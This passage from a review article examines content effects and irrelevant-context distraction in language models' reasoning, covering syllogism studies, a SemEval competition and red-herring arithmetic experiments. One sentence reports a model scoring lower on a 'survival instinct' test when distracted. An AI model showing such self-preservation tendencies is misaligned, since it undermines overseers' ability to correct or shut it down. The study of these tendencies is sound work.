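| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 people) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 people) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 people) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

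In the first experiment, validity made no difference to acceptance when the conclusion was believable. Across all four combinations of validity and believability, believability raised acceptance by 65 points and validity by only 19. The effects were closer in the second experiment, at 38.5 points for believability and 34.5 for validity. The third experiment's instructions put more stress on logical necessity, but the belief effect was still large.

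Belief affected judgements of invalid arguments more than judgements of valid ones, and Evans and colleagues offer three possible reasons. People may check the logic only when they dislike the conclusion. They may not realise that a valid conclusion must follow from the premises, not just be consistent with them. Or the materials may have been uneven, since raters put believable conclusions near the top of a seven-point scale but unbelievable ones only about a point below its middle.

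The third experiment also bears on whether people lack a rule or apply it unreliably. Each person judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 people who accepted one of them, nine accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected it, eight accepted the other. If some people had reasoned by logic and the rest by belief, the same people should have accepted both arguments. It seems more likely that each person had some grasp of the logic and sometimes let belief override it.

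### The card task and early tests of language models

Psychologists have found a similar effect of topic in a task that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break it. Many people choose A and 4. Leaving out the 7 means missing a modus tollens, and turning over the 4 assumes that an even number also requires a vowel, as in affirming the consequent. People do much better when the rule has the same form but is a familiar social one, such as that anyone drinking beer must be over 18.

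Lampinen and colleagues tested language models on syllogisms and card problems in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024, first released in 2022). Like people, the models answered more accurately when the content supported the logic.

*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. Eisape and colleagues found systematic biases, including sensitivity to the order of the terms, even in the largest of Google's PaLM 2 models. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that shortcuts already known from human psychology could account for the behaviour of models that had received no further training. According to *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues, 2026), this line of work suggests that training small and medium-sized models on solved syllogisms reduces the bias more than putting examples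 in the prompt.

### Fourteen models and 160 syllogisms

In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) tested 14 models from eight organisations. They adapted 40 syllogisms from psychological studies and made three more versions of each: one with nonsense words, one with the premises in the opposite order, and one with both changes. In the nonsense-word versions, "All calculators are machines" became "All blargs are zimons".

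The models had to answer "correct" if the conclusion followed and "incorrect" if it did not. Poddar and colleagues tried four prompts and three randomness settings, which gave 26,880 judgements.

Six models exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 99.6 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at 99.5. Five models scored below 70 per cent, and the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 51.9, close to guessing. Size alone does not explain the ranking, because Llama 3.3 70B scored only 69.8, far below the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

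The results on the reworded versions are good evidence that the best models judged syllogisms by their form. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on all four versions of a syllogism 99 per cent of the time. Memory of the published originals cannot easily explain this, because the nonsense versions were new.

However, consistency is only informative alongside accuracy. Llama 3.2 3B was consistent 75 per cent of the time but accepted 16 per cent of the valid arguments. A model that answers "incorrect" to nearly every argument will be consistent whatever words the arguments use.

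Adding four solved examples to the prompt lowered average accuracy from 82.7 to 79.1 per cent, and telling models to think step by step made little difference. The step-by-step prompt also told models to reply with exactly one word, so those that do not reason before answering may have had no room to write any steps.

To measure belief bias, Poddar and colleagues split the syllogisms into congruent ones, where logic and believability agree, and incongruent ones, where they conflict. They subtracted each model's accuracy on incongruent items from its accuracy on congruent items. Twelve of the 14 models did better on congruent items, and the average gap was 10.8 points. The gap was between 0.8 and 1.9 points for the four most accurate models and 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

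### How a habit of answering "invalid" imitates belief bias

Most of that average gap may have nothing to do with belief, because the four combinations of validity and believability were very unequal in size. The set had 76 valid and 84 invalid syllogisms, of which 38 had believable conclusions and 82 were congruent. These totals imply that 18 were valid and believable, 58 valid and unbelievable, 20 invalid and believable, and 64 invalid and unbelievable. The sizes were unequal because Poddar and colleagues grouped the 80 nonsense conclusions with the unbelievable ones.

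A model that answered "invalid" to every item would get 64 of the 82 congruent items right (78 per cent) but only 20 of the 78 incongruent ones (26 per cent). It would appear to have a belief bias of 52 points, even though the content of the items had no effect on its answers.

The same arithmetic works for less extreme cases. If a model's chance of accepting an argument depends only on whether the argument is valid, the expected gap is 52.4 points × (share of invalid arguments rejected − share of valid arguments accepted). Poddar and colleagues report enough figures to calculate both shares for each model.

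| Model | Valid arguments accepted (%) | Invalid arguments rejected (%) | Reported bias (points) | Gap expected without belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92 | 100 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87 | 91 | 12.5 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43 | 100 | 28.0 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47 | 91 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93 | 46 | −13.7 | −24.6 |
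| Llama 3.2 3B | 16 | 98 | 46.9 | 42.9 |

Llama 3.2 3B has a reported belief bias of 46.9 points, but its general tendency to answer "invalid" would produce about 43 of them. Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking also has a large reported bias, but it shows no sign of a belief effect beyond this tendency. Across all 14 models, the tendency accounts for about 7 of the 10.8 points of reported bias.

Some belief bias probably remains. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Llama 3.3 70B exceed the expected gap by 8 to 10 points. Gemma 3 27B appears to have a reversed bias in the original results, but it accepts so many arguments that its gap should have been even more negative, so believability may have influenced it in the usual direction. These differences from the expected gap could also arise because some cells contain harder argument forms than others.

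Leaving out the nonsense items would have removed most of the problem. The other 80 items split into cells of 18, 20, 20 and 22, so a model that always answered "invalid" would show a gap of only 5 points.

Poddar and colleagues also claim that models excel at formal logic but struggle to judge plausibility. They base this on marking the same answers a second time, counting "correct" as "believable" and "incorrect" as "unbelievable". The average score fell from 81.7 to 56.2 per cent, and the best models scored about 52 per cent.

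The models were told to judge only whether the conclusion followed, so the experiment doesn't test whether they can tell a plausible statement from an implausible one. A perfect logician would match the believability labels only on the 82 congruent items, where validity and believability agree, and would score 51 per cent. The best models' low scores against these labels are therefore a by-product of good logic. Llama 3.2 3B scored highest against them, at 73.7 per cent, but always answering "incorrect" would have scored 76 per cent.

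### A competition on form and content

In early 2026, SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, ran a contest on separating logical form from content. The organisers released 960 English syllogisms for training, split almost evenly among the four combinations of validity and plausibility, and ranked the entries on 191 others. In one training item, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but does not follow from them. Further contests added irrelevant premises, 11 more languages, or both.

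The organisers wanted to reward accuracy and penalise bias in a single number:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and accuracy is a percentage. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) explain in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* that the content effect is the average of four gaps in accuracy. Two of the gaps compare plausible with implausible arguments of the same validity, and only these measure belief bias. The other two compare valid with invalid arguments of the same plausibility, and measure a model's tendency to favour one answer, which also distorted the results of Poddar and colleagues.

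For example, a system that makes one mistake on the 191 test items has an accuracy of 99.48 per cent. If the mistake falls in a cell of 47 items, accuracy in that cell is 97.87 per cent, 2.13 points below the other cells. Two of the four comparisons involve this cell, so the gaps are 2.13, 2.13, 0 and 0, and the content effect is 1.06. The score is then 99.48 / (1 + ln 2.06), or about 57.7, which is more than 42 points below the perfect score of 100.

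Two teams received that score, according to the results reproduced in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026). The team just above them made four errors, for an accuracy of 97.91 per cent, but scored 95.81, 38 points more than the teams with one error. Its content effect was 0.02, so its errors must have fallen almost evenly across the cells.

Kartáč and colleagues object that the score punishes small effects too hard. With perfect accuracy, a rise in the content effect from 0 to 1 would cost 41 points, while a rise from 10 to 11 would cost less than one. And small content effects occur by chance. For a system that is equally accurate in every cell, they calculate that the average measured effect is roughly

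200 × √(a(1 − a) / πN)

where a is the accuracy as a fraction and N is the number of items in each cell. With 48 items per cell and 98 per cent accuracy, that comes to about 2.3, enough to bring the score below 50. When they compared the competition entries with simulated unbiased systems, only four entries had a content effect that chance could not easily explain.

The teams built their entries to avoid belief bias, so their results don't show that ordinary language models are free of it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model that Muhamad and colleagues also tested without special machinery, is a better guide. It judged 98.4 per cent of the English test items correctly, with a content effect of 2.1. The formula gives about 2.0 for an unbiased system with the same accuracy, so there is no good evidence that believability affected the model's judgements.

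Muhamad and colleagues nonetheless report a case of "plausibility bias" in this model. Gemini accepted the argument that no bikes are cars, every bike is a vehicle, and therefore some vehicles are bikes. The official label is "invalid", but the conclusion follows from the second premise alone if bikes exist, and the competition adopted the convention that "all A are B" implies that there are some As. Although the argument breaks the traditional layout of a syllogism, because "bikes" should drop out of the conclusion, it is valid under that convention. Kartáč and colleagues list an argument of the same form among those with ambiguous labels.

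Faulty labels were more common in the training set. Among the first 500 items, Kartáč and colleagues found that ten of their system's 21 apparent errors were mistakes in the official answers, and only two were clear errors by the system. In one mislabelled item, the premises are that every animal is flightless and every bird is an animal, and the conclusion is that there are no birds that are not flightless. The argument is valid, but the organisers had marked it invalid.

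### Handing the form to a logic program

In many entries, a language model extracted the form of the argument and a conventional program decided whether that form was valid. If the model extracts the form correctly, the topic cannot influence the verdict, because the program treats a word like "bird" as a label with no meaning.

Muhamad and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in a standard shape such as "All B are A. All C are B. All C are A." A short program then identified the type of each sentence and the position of the shared term, and checked whether that combination was in a table of the 24 valid forms. Accuracy rose from 98.4 to 100 per cent. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used a similar table and also scored 100 per cent. At least nine of the 35 entries in the basic English contest had a perfect score.

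Smaller models had more room to improve. Kartáč and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 translate each sentence separately into logical notation. For example, "Every bird is an animal" becomes "for every x, if x is a bird, then x is an animal". A theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, then tried to derive the conclusion. The prover does not assume that birds exist, so the researchers added that assumption where the competition's convention required it.

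In another test, the model received its own formulas and had to do the prover's job itself. The table shows the results on 500 training items.

| Who does what | Accuracy (%) | Content effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The model judges the English argument | 84.2 | 14.7 |
| The model translates, then judges the formulas | 79.2 | 20.2 |
| The model translates, and the prover judges | 95.8 | 2.3 |

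The last two rows start from the same kind of translation, so the 17-point difference between them comes from this small model's weakness at working out what follows, not from misunderstanding the English. The model's formulas still contained words such as "bird" and "animal", which may be why writing them did not reduce the content effect.

Abi Akl and colleagues tried logical notation without a prover. They trained Flan-T5-large, a model with fewer than a billion parameters, to classify the syllogisms. It scored 90 per cent on the test set from English alone, 89 per cent from English with logical formulas, and 61 per cent from formulas alone. In a version already trained on another set of logic problems, adding formulas to the English lowered accuracy from 93.2 to 90.6 per cent and the content effect from 9.6 to 8.6 points, which gave the team's best combined score. The researchers conclude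 that formal notation can reduce content bias, though a one-point difference on 191 items could easily be chance.

Translating arguments into logical form also introduces errors. Akinfaderin and Diallo had a language model extract each argument's form and a prover decide whether it was valid, and accuracy was only 74.7 per cent. The system rejected about 98 per cent of the invalid arguments but accepted only about 52 per cent of the valid ones. In one valid argument, the model read "There are no humans that are not made of glass" as a "no" sentence, although the double negative makes it an "all" sentence. Such a mistake nearly always makes a valid argument invalid but rarely makes an invalid one valid.

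The official content effect for this system was 26.3, among the worst in any of these papers. Yet its accuracy on believable and unbelievable arguments differed by only 3 points when the arguments were valid and by less than 1 point when they were invalid. Almost all of its measured content effect came from the gap between valid and invalid arguments, so a system can have a very high official content effect even when belief has almost no influence on it.

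Akinfaderin and Diallo got better results by using the prover only to settle close votes among five combinations of model and prompt. They took disagreement as a sign that the topic had misled some of the models. The prover reversed the majority 30 times, 19 correctly and 11 wrongly. Accuracy rose from 93.4 to 94.3 per cent, a net gain of eight answers in 960, which is too few to confirm their explanation.

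Extracting an argument's form can also fail in other languages. Muhamad and colleagues describe a valid English argument about dogs, poodles and canines. In the French version, "dog" and "canine" had both become "chien", so the premise that all dogs are canines became "all dogs are dogs". The program then found two terms instead of the required three and rejected the argument. Translating into English before extracting the form raised accuracy across the 12 languages from 96.9 to 100 per cent.

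Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, reached 100 per cent in English without a prover or a lookup table. They trained a small network on about 23,500 syllogisms, most of them generated by a program that covered all 256 forms, with ordinary nouns in some and meaningless symbols in others. They added several techniques to suppress belief bias, but the network scored 100 in the basic English contest without them, so the training data were evidently enough. A network that has learned to sort 256 forms under any vocabulary is applying a rule in the sense used here, but the rule is narrow, and the network's success is little evidence of how it would handle arguments that are not syllogisms.

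### Duties and permissions

Topic can also affect deontic reasoning, which is reasoning about what people must or may do. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave five models one-premise inferences such as "it is not permitted to do this, so it is not obligatory", without any solved examples. They filled each inference form with three kinds of content: sentences that agree with common sense, sentences that contradict it ("It is not obligatory to care for your children"), and nonsense.

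| Accuracy (%) | In line with common sense | Nonsense | Against common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 87.3 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0 | 81.4 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.5 | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.0 | 60.0 | 72.7 |

GPT-4o's 22-point gap is large, and its score on nonsense falls between the other two, as one would expect if common sense helped in one case and interfered in the other. The two Llama models fit this explanation less well because they scored lowest on nonsense.

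Ozeki and colleagues describe the fifth model, Microsoft's Phi-4, as an exception that did best on problems that contradict common sense, scoring 88.0 per cent on those and 75.9 per cent on problems that agree with it. These two figures are almost certainly swapped. The other models' percentages imply 200 problems that agree with common sense and 220 that contradict it. No whole number of correct answers out of 220 gives 88.0 per cent, but 176 out of 200 does. Swapping the figures also reproduces Phi-4's overall score of 82.5 per cent exactly. With this correction, all five models would have done better when the content agreed with common sense.

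Belief bias was weaker and less regular in deontic syllogisms, such as "All first-year students must submit assignments; Mia is not required to; so Mia is not a first-year student". GPT-4o scored 83 per cent when the content was sensible and 79 per cent when it contradicted common sense. Llama 3.3 70B scored 71 per cent on both, and Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better when the content contradicted common sense.

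Some apparent errors depend on wording. Anything obligatory is also permitted, so Ozeki and colleagues expected models to accept the step from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o rejected it because "can choose to" implies an option. That is a natural reading of the English, and on that reading the model was right. Changing the content often changes the phrasing too, so wording may explain some of the difference in results between topics.

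Ozeki and colleagues also tested whether models reason better about social rules, as people do in the card task. They compared problems about duties with problems of the same form about what is certain or possible. GPT-4o scored higher on duties in syllogisms (78 per cent against 63) but lower in one-premise inferences (84 per cent against 94). They cite Seals and Shalin (2024), who found that models reason better about social content, though the advantage was smaller than it is in people.

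## Red herrings: experiments that add irrelevant material

A researcher can add an irrelevant passage to a problem and leave the rest unchanged, whereas swapping an argument's topic changes nearly every sentence. In this paired design, the model solves the problem with and without the passage, and the difference between the two scores measures how much the passage affects its performance.

Both versions contain the same problem, so a difference in difficulty between problems can't explain the result, but other things could. The added passage may be more relevant than its writer thinks. It also makes the problem longer, which alone could lower the score, so a full test needs a third version with obviously irrelevant padding. A model that has memorised a published problem may also fail to recognise it once the wording changes, in which case the lower score reflects lost recall.

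### School arithmetic

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added single irrelevant sentences to 100 school word problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the model must work out Jessica's age now. The added sentence states that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. The answer is 24 with or without it.

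Shi and colleagues gave Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, one worked example before each problem. It solved 95.0 per cent of the original problems and 72.4 per cent of a sample of 4,000 altered ones. In one original problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. When the researchers added that a neighbour buys shampoo every ten months, Codex multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96, an error that doesn't use the irrelevant number. With a different prompt, it wrote that Maria, the buyer, needed a new bar every ten months, and answered $960.

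Some added sentences did more harm than others.

| Feature of the added sentence | Accuracy when it resembles the problem (%) | Accuracy when it does not (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 63.1 | 80.7 |
| People mentioned | 68.3 | 76.6 |
| Size of the number | 70.2 | 74.6 |

Part of the overall drop probably isn't due to distraction. Shi and colleagues chose the 100 problems because at least one of their prompting methods had solved them. On an unselected set, the same prompt solved only 60.3 per cent. Some successes on the chosen problems were therefore lucky, and almost any change of wording would have turned a few of them into failures. The comparisons in the table avoid this difficulty because all the altered problems come from the same 100.

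Codex could often solve the problems it had got wrong. When it answered each problem 20 times and Shi and colleagues took the most common answer, accuracy rose to 88.1 per cent, as the unreliable-rules hypothesis predicts. They also report that at least one of the 20 answers was right for 99.7 per cent of the problems. That standard is lenient, because a model with a one-in-five chance of success on each attempt would meet it almost 99 per cent of the time.

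Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, added clauses that are harder to dismiss. In one of their problems, reprinted by CDO Magazine, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but models tended to subtract the five smaller kiwis. Accuracy fell by 17.5 per cent for OpenAI's o1-preview, which did best, and by 65 per cent for Microsoft's Phi-3. Giving the models solved examples with similar clauses did not eliminate the errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns, probably because the problems in their training data had contained only the information needed to solve them.

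### Were the added clauses irrelevant?

Someone who reads a short word problem may fairly expect every detail to have a purpose, so they might take a mention of five small kiwis to mean that those kiwis don't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a test of this objection. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the altered problems, so the new experiment used 945 clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant and kept 117.

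One rejected clause stated that three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. That plausibly changes the score, so a model that took it into account would have been marked wrong for a sensible answer.

Accuracy fell about as much with all 945 clauses as in the original experiment, where GPT-4o dropped from 94.9 to 63.0 per cent. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points with only the 117 approved clauses, too little to distinguish from chance. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* concludes that the 2024 findings no longer describe leading models. But GPT-4o was tested in both experiments, so the choice of clauses explains more of the difference than any progress between models.

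The selection may also have favoured the models. GPT-5.5 approved a clause about unpaid days off in an earlier month, but rejected one about last month's sale price and one about the weight of last season's bags. All three describe the past, and a careful reader can ignore them. The rejected ones are more tempting because they give a second value for a quantity the solver needs, so the filter may have removed real red herrings along with the unfair clauses. Claude Opus, as a second judge, kept 36 per cent of the clauses and agreed only weakly with GPT-5.5. The models still showed no detectable loss on Opus's larger selection.

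An earlier result suggests that the objection does not explain every error. If a model erred only because it assumed that every detail matters, telling it otherwise should help a great deal. When Shi and colleagues told Codex to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information", its accuracy rose from 72.4 to 77.8 per cent, recovering only about a quarter of the loss. Codex also did worse when problems included sentences about somebody's shoe size, which few readers would think relevant to the price of a fairground ride.

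The objection also does not rule out pattern-matching. A model that has learned from school exercises to use every number is still following a cue that usually goes with the right answer, even if relying on that cue is reasonable.

Shi and colleagues cite three psychological studies, published between 1979 and 2002, in which irrelevant information also lowered the accuracy of some children and even some adults. They did not give their own problems to people, so there is no human score to compare with Codex's loss of 23 points.

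### Sixty problems in graduate economics

Akimitsu applied the paired design to 60 graduate microeconomics problems on subjects such as monopoly, labour supply and price ceilings. A typical problem is 226 words long, and the red herring adds about 37. Each problem has four versions, with or without the red herring and with or without a request for a complete explanation. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times, which gave 45,402 scored answers.

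Akimitsu estimated the effect with this equation:

y = β₁d + β₂e + β₃(d × e) + model + problem + error

Here y is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, d is 1 if the red herring is present, and e is 1 if the prompt asks for an explanation. The "model" and "problem" terms account for differences in model ability and problem difficulty. β₁ is the effect of the red herring, and β₃ is the change in that effect when the prompt asks for an explanation. β₃ was close to zero. With that term left out, β₁ was −0.123, meaning the red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points.

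Accuracy on the clean problems was 58.7 per cent, so the red herring reduced the number of right answers by about a fifth. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop in accuracy runs from 7.6 to 17.6 points. It is wide despite the large number of answers because they all concern the same 60 problems, and some red herrings may be much more harmful than others. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with the red herring. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.2 points, and the largest loss was 27.3 points.

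The versions that requested an explanation show where the models went wrong.

| Share of answers (%) | Clean | With red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62.2 | 49.1 |
| Reasoning correct | 57.9 | 45.9 |
| Final answer follows from the reasoning shown | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Explanation given | 93.2 | 92.4 |

Correct reasoning fell by 12 points, while coherence, the match between the reasoning and the final answer, barely changed. The models' answers usually still followed from their reasoning, but the reasoning had begun with a mistake. This can happen in microeconomics problems because the solver must first decide what sort of situation the problem describes, such as whether a budget limit has any effect. If that decision is wrong, it leads to a wrong answer even when every later step is sound.

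Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points, but the red herring lowered accuracy by as much with the request as without it. The models' difficulty ratings did not appear to reflect this effect. The models rated problems with a red herring as 0.18 points easier on a ten-point scale, though a difference that small could be chance.

The red herring also lowered accuracy more on problems that a model had rated easy (17.6 points in the easiest quarter) than on those it had rated hard (6.1 points). This is partly because a red herring can't lower accuracy on problems that a model always gets wrong anyway. Models had failed every attempt without the red herring at 42 per cent of the problems they rated hardest, against 14 per cent of those they rated easiest. The pattern weakened when Akimitsu left out problems that a model had rarely solved.

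Another language model, xAI's Grok 4.3, graded most of the answers. A second judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with it on 97.6 per cent of a sample. A simple matching rule graded 7,434 answers without a judge, and the loss on those was larger, at 21 points. The grading is therefore unlikely to have caused the effect.

A more serious limitation is that Akimitsu withheld the problems to keep them out of training data and printed no sample. Researchers can request them, but readers of the paper can't check whether the added passages are irrelevant, which matters given the trouble with the arithmetic clauses. The experiment also lacks a version with harmless padding, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from the extra length.

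### Does a reasoning mode protect a model?

A model that writes out steps before answering has more chances to identify a passage as irrelevant. Akimitsu therefore compared 17 models that reason by default, 16 that reason only on request, and five with no reasoning mode. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Type of model | Clean (%) | With red herring (%) | Points lost | Share of right answers lost (%) |
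|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 66.5 | 55.1 | 11.4 | 17 |
| Can reason, off by default | 54.9 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 23 |
| No reasoning mode | 44.3 | 30.4 | 13.9 | 31 |

The differences in points lost were not statistically significant (p = 0.67), and Akimitsu's headline is that reasoning ability "confers no protection". That claim is stronger than the evidence allows, as Akimitsu partly concedes. Data that are compatible with no difference may also be compatible with a large one. Akimitsu estimates that models with no reasoning mode lost 2.6 points more than models that reason by default, with a standard error of 3.0, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 3.5 points less to 8.7 points more. With only five models in the group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful amount of protection.

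The choice of measure also matters. Models that reason by default lost about 17 per cent of their right answers, and models without a reasoning mode lost about 31 per cent. If a red herring spoils a certain fraction of otherwise correct solutions, the share of right answers lost is the better measure, and it suggests that reasoning models are less easily misled. But the two groups also differ in age, size and training, so neither measure isolates the effect of reasoning.

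Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, compared reasoning models that answer questions about images with the ordinary models they were built from. They added accurate but irrelevant details to 506 images, and people checked every one. Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.3 points of accuracy, while five reasoning versions of it lost between 8.1 and 12.8. The newer Qwen3-VL lost 1.2 points, or about six questions, and its reasoning version lost 4.0, or about 20 questions.

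In these families, training a model to reason made it somewhat easier to distract. The reasoning versions handled blurred and noisy images about as well as the originals, so weaker image perception does not explain the difference. But the extra training may have had effects besides making the models reason, and the result does not hold for every reasoning model. GPT-5 lost 3.6 points, compared with 7.5 for the older GPT-4o.

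### Documents, chat histories and look-alikes

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) includes some of the padding conditions that Akimitsu's design lacks. It tested seven reasoning models on 2,766 questions from 11 existing tests of mathematics, science, document search, social bias, tool use and other abilities. Each question appeared alone, with random documents, with an unrelated chat history, and with a passage that resembled the question but did not help to answer it.

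Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9.0 per cent with random documents, 19.6 per cent with a chat history and 38.3 per cent with look-alikes. The largest fall was 80.6 per cent, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model. These percentages exaggerate the typical loss because Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, an average that very low scores dominate. The small model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which greatly lowered its average. With an ordinary average, the losses are still large, at about 45 per cent for the small model and about 29 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

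The look-alikes lowered scores on different tests depending on the model. The table shows scores without and with them on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and on questions that require combining facts from several documents.

| Model | AIME, alone | AIME, look-alike | Documents, alone | Documents, look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 83.2 | 84.0 | 33.0 |
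| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 90.0 | 77.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.0 | 41.4 | 70.0 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 56.0 | 45.2 | 65.0 | 28.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly unaffected on the contest problems but lost most of its accuracy on the documents, while DeepSeek-R1 did the reverse. A model's susceptibility to distraction therefore depends on the task.

Lee and colleagues also claim that random material alone can make models less safe. Their example is Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on a test of social bias, but their results table lists the 60.5 under look-alikes. With random documents, the model scored 90.0. A better example is the same model's fall from 84.4 to 53.7 on a test of survival instinct when it was given an unrelated chat history.

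Gemini 2.5 Pro generated most of the look-alikes. An automatic check removed any that changed or gave away the answer, which eliminated only 2.7 per cent of the questions. GPT-5.5 had applied a stricter test to the arithmetic clauses and discarded the 88 per cent that a reasonable solver might use. Some of the look-alikes might have failed that test.

As the added material became more similar to the question, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the extra reasoning seems to have gone into working out whether similar material was relevant. A confusing passage could cause both longer reasoning and mistakes, so this result doesn't show that longer reasoning causes mistakes. Akimitsu found no such increase, and the models in that study answered about 12 per cent faster when a red herring was present.

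### A hundred and twenty-eight irrelevant rules

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) report a contrary result from formal logic. They gave 16 open models a chain of four rules, such as "if A then B; if B then C", with random letter strings in place of A, B and C. Told that the first item was true, the model had to say whether the last was true, false or indeterminate, which takes four applications of modus ponens. The researchers then mixed in up to 128 irrelevant rules about other strings and tried 20 prompts at each level.

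Six models answered every prompt correctly even with 128 irrelevant rules, 32 for every useful one. Other models did worse, with DeepSeek-R1 14B falling to 65 per cent accuracy at 64 irrelevant rules and Llama 3.1 8B to 90 per cent at 32. These figures are rough because each level had only 20 prompts. For the 65 per cent result, the true rate could be anywhere from 43 to 82 per cent.

The perfect scores need careful interpretation because the right answer was always "True", just as it was always "Yes" in the modus tollens contest. Another part of the experiment helps to identify models that answer "True" whatever the rules are. In that part, Islam and colleagues added a premise that contradicted a step in a chain of five rules, and counted "Indeterminate" as correct.

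| Model | Correct with irrelevant rules (%) | Correct with a contradiction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 100 (128 rules) | 72.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 100 (128 rules) | 47.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 (128 rules) | 42.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 100 (128 rules) | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 (128 rules) | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 65 (64 rules) | 52.5 |

The contradiction test is debatable. The prompt did not tell the models to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict, and "True" is defensible because contradictory premises imply everything in classical logic. Still, the test shows that gpt-oss 20B could give another answer when the premises changed, which makes its perfect score with 128 irrelevant rules more convincing. Mistral Small and Gemma 3 did not show this, so their perfect scores could reflect either sound reasoning or a fixed habit of answering "True".

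*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) describes a better safeguard. Models must decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, and a model that answers "yes" must also give values that satisfy them, so it gets no credit for merely favoring "yes". The paper also separates the conditions that determine the answer from irrelevant ones, because lengthening a problem may add both kinds.

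### What makes irrelevant material harmful

Irrelevant material seems to do more harm when it resembles the question. The best evidence comes from comparisons within a single experiment, where the models and problems stay the same. Shi and colleagues found that an added sentence on the problem's own topic lowered Codex's score by 17.6 points more than one on another topic. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, documents that resembled the question lowered all seven models' overall averages more than random documents did.

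In the chains of rules, the irrelevant rules resembled the useful ones only in grammar and shared no terms with them. A model could find the next step just by looking for the rule that began with the string it had just reached, and no irrelevant rule began with that string. The small kiwis, by contrast, are among the kiwis that the solver has to count, and last month's price could be used in the calculation in place of today's. A model has to understand the problem to reject details like these.

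This fits the pattern hypothesis, which predicts that errors rise most when the added material resembles what is usually relevant. The amount of material also has an effect, as the unreliable-rules hypothesis predicts. Random documents and chat histories lowered the scores of all seven models in *Lost in the Noise*, and several small models began to fail on the formal chains only when there were many irrelevant rules. The two causes can operate together, and their relative strength seems to differ between models.

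A direct test would add rules that branch off the real chain, such as "if B then X" beside "if B then C", and include questions whose answer is "False". The model would then have to choose between relevant and irrelevant rules, but the logic would stay just as simple. Islam and colleagues kept the two sets of strings separate, so their experiment shows that some models can ignore unrelated material, but doesn't establish that they can ignore a formal red herring.

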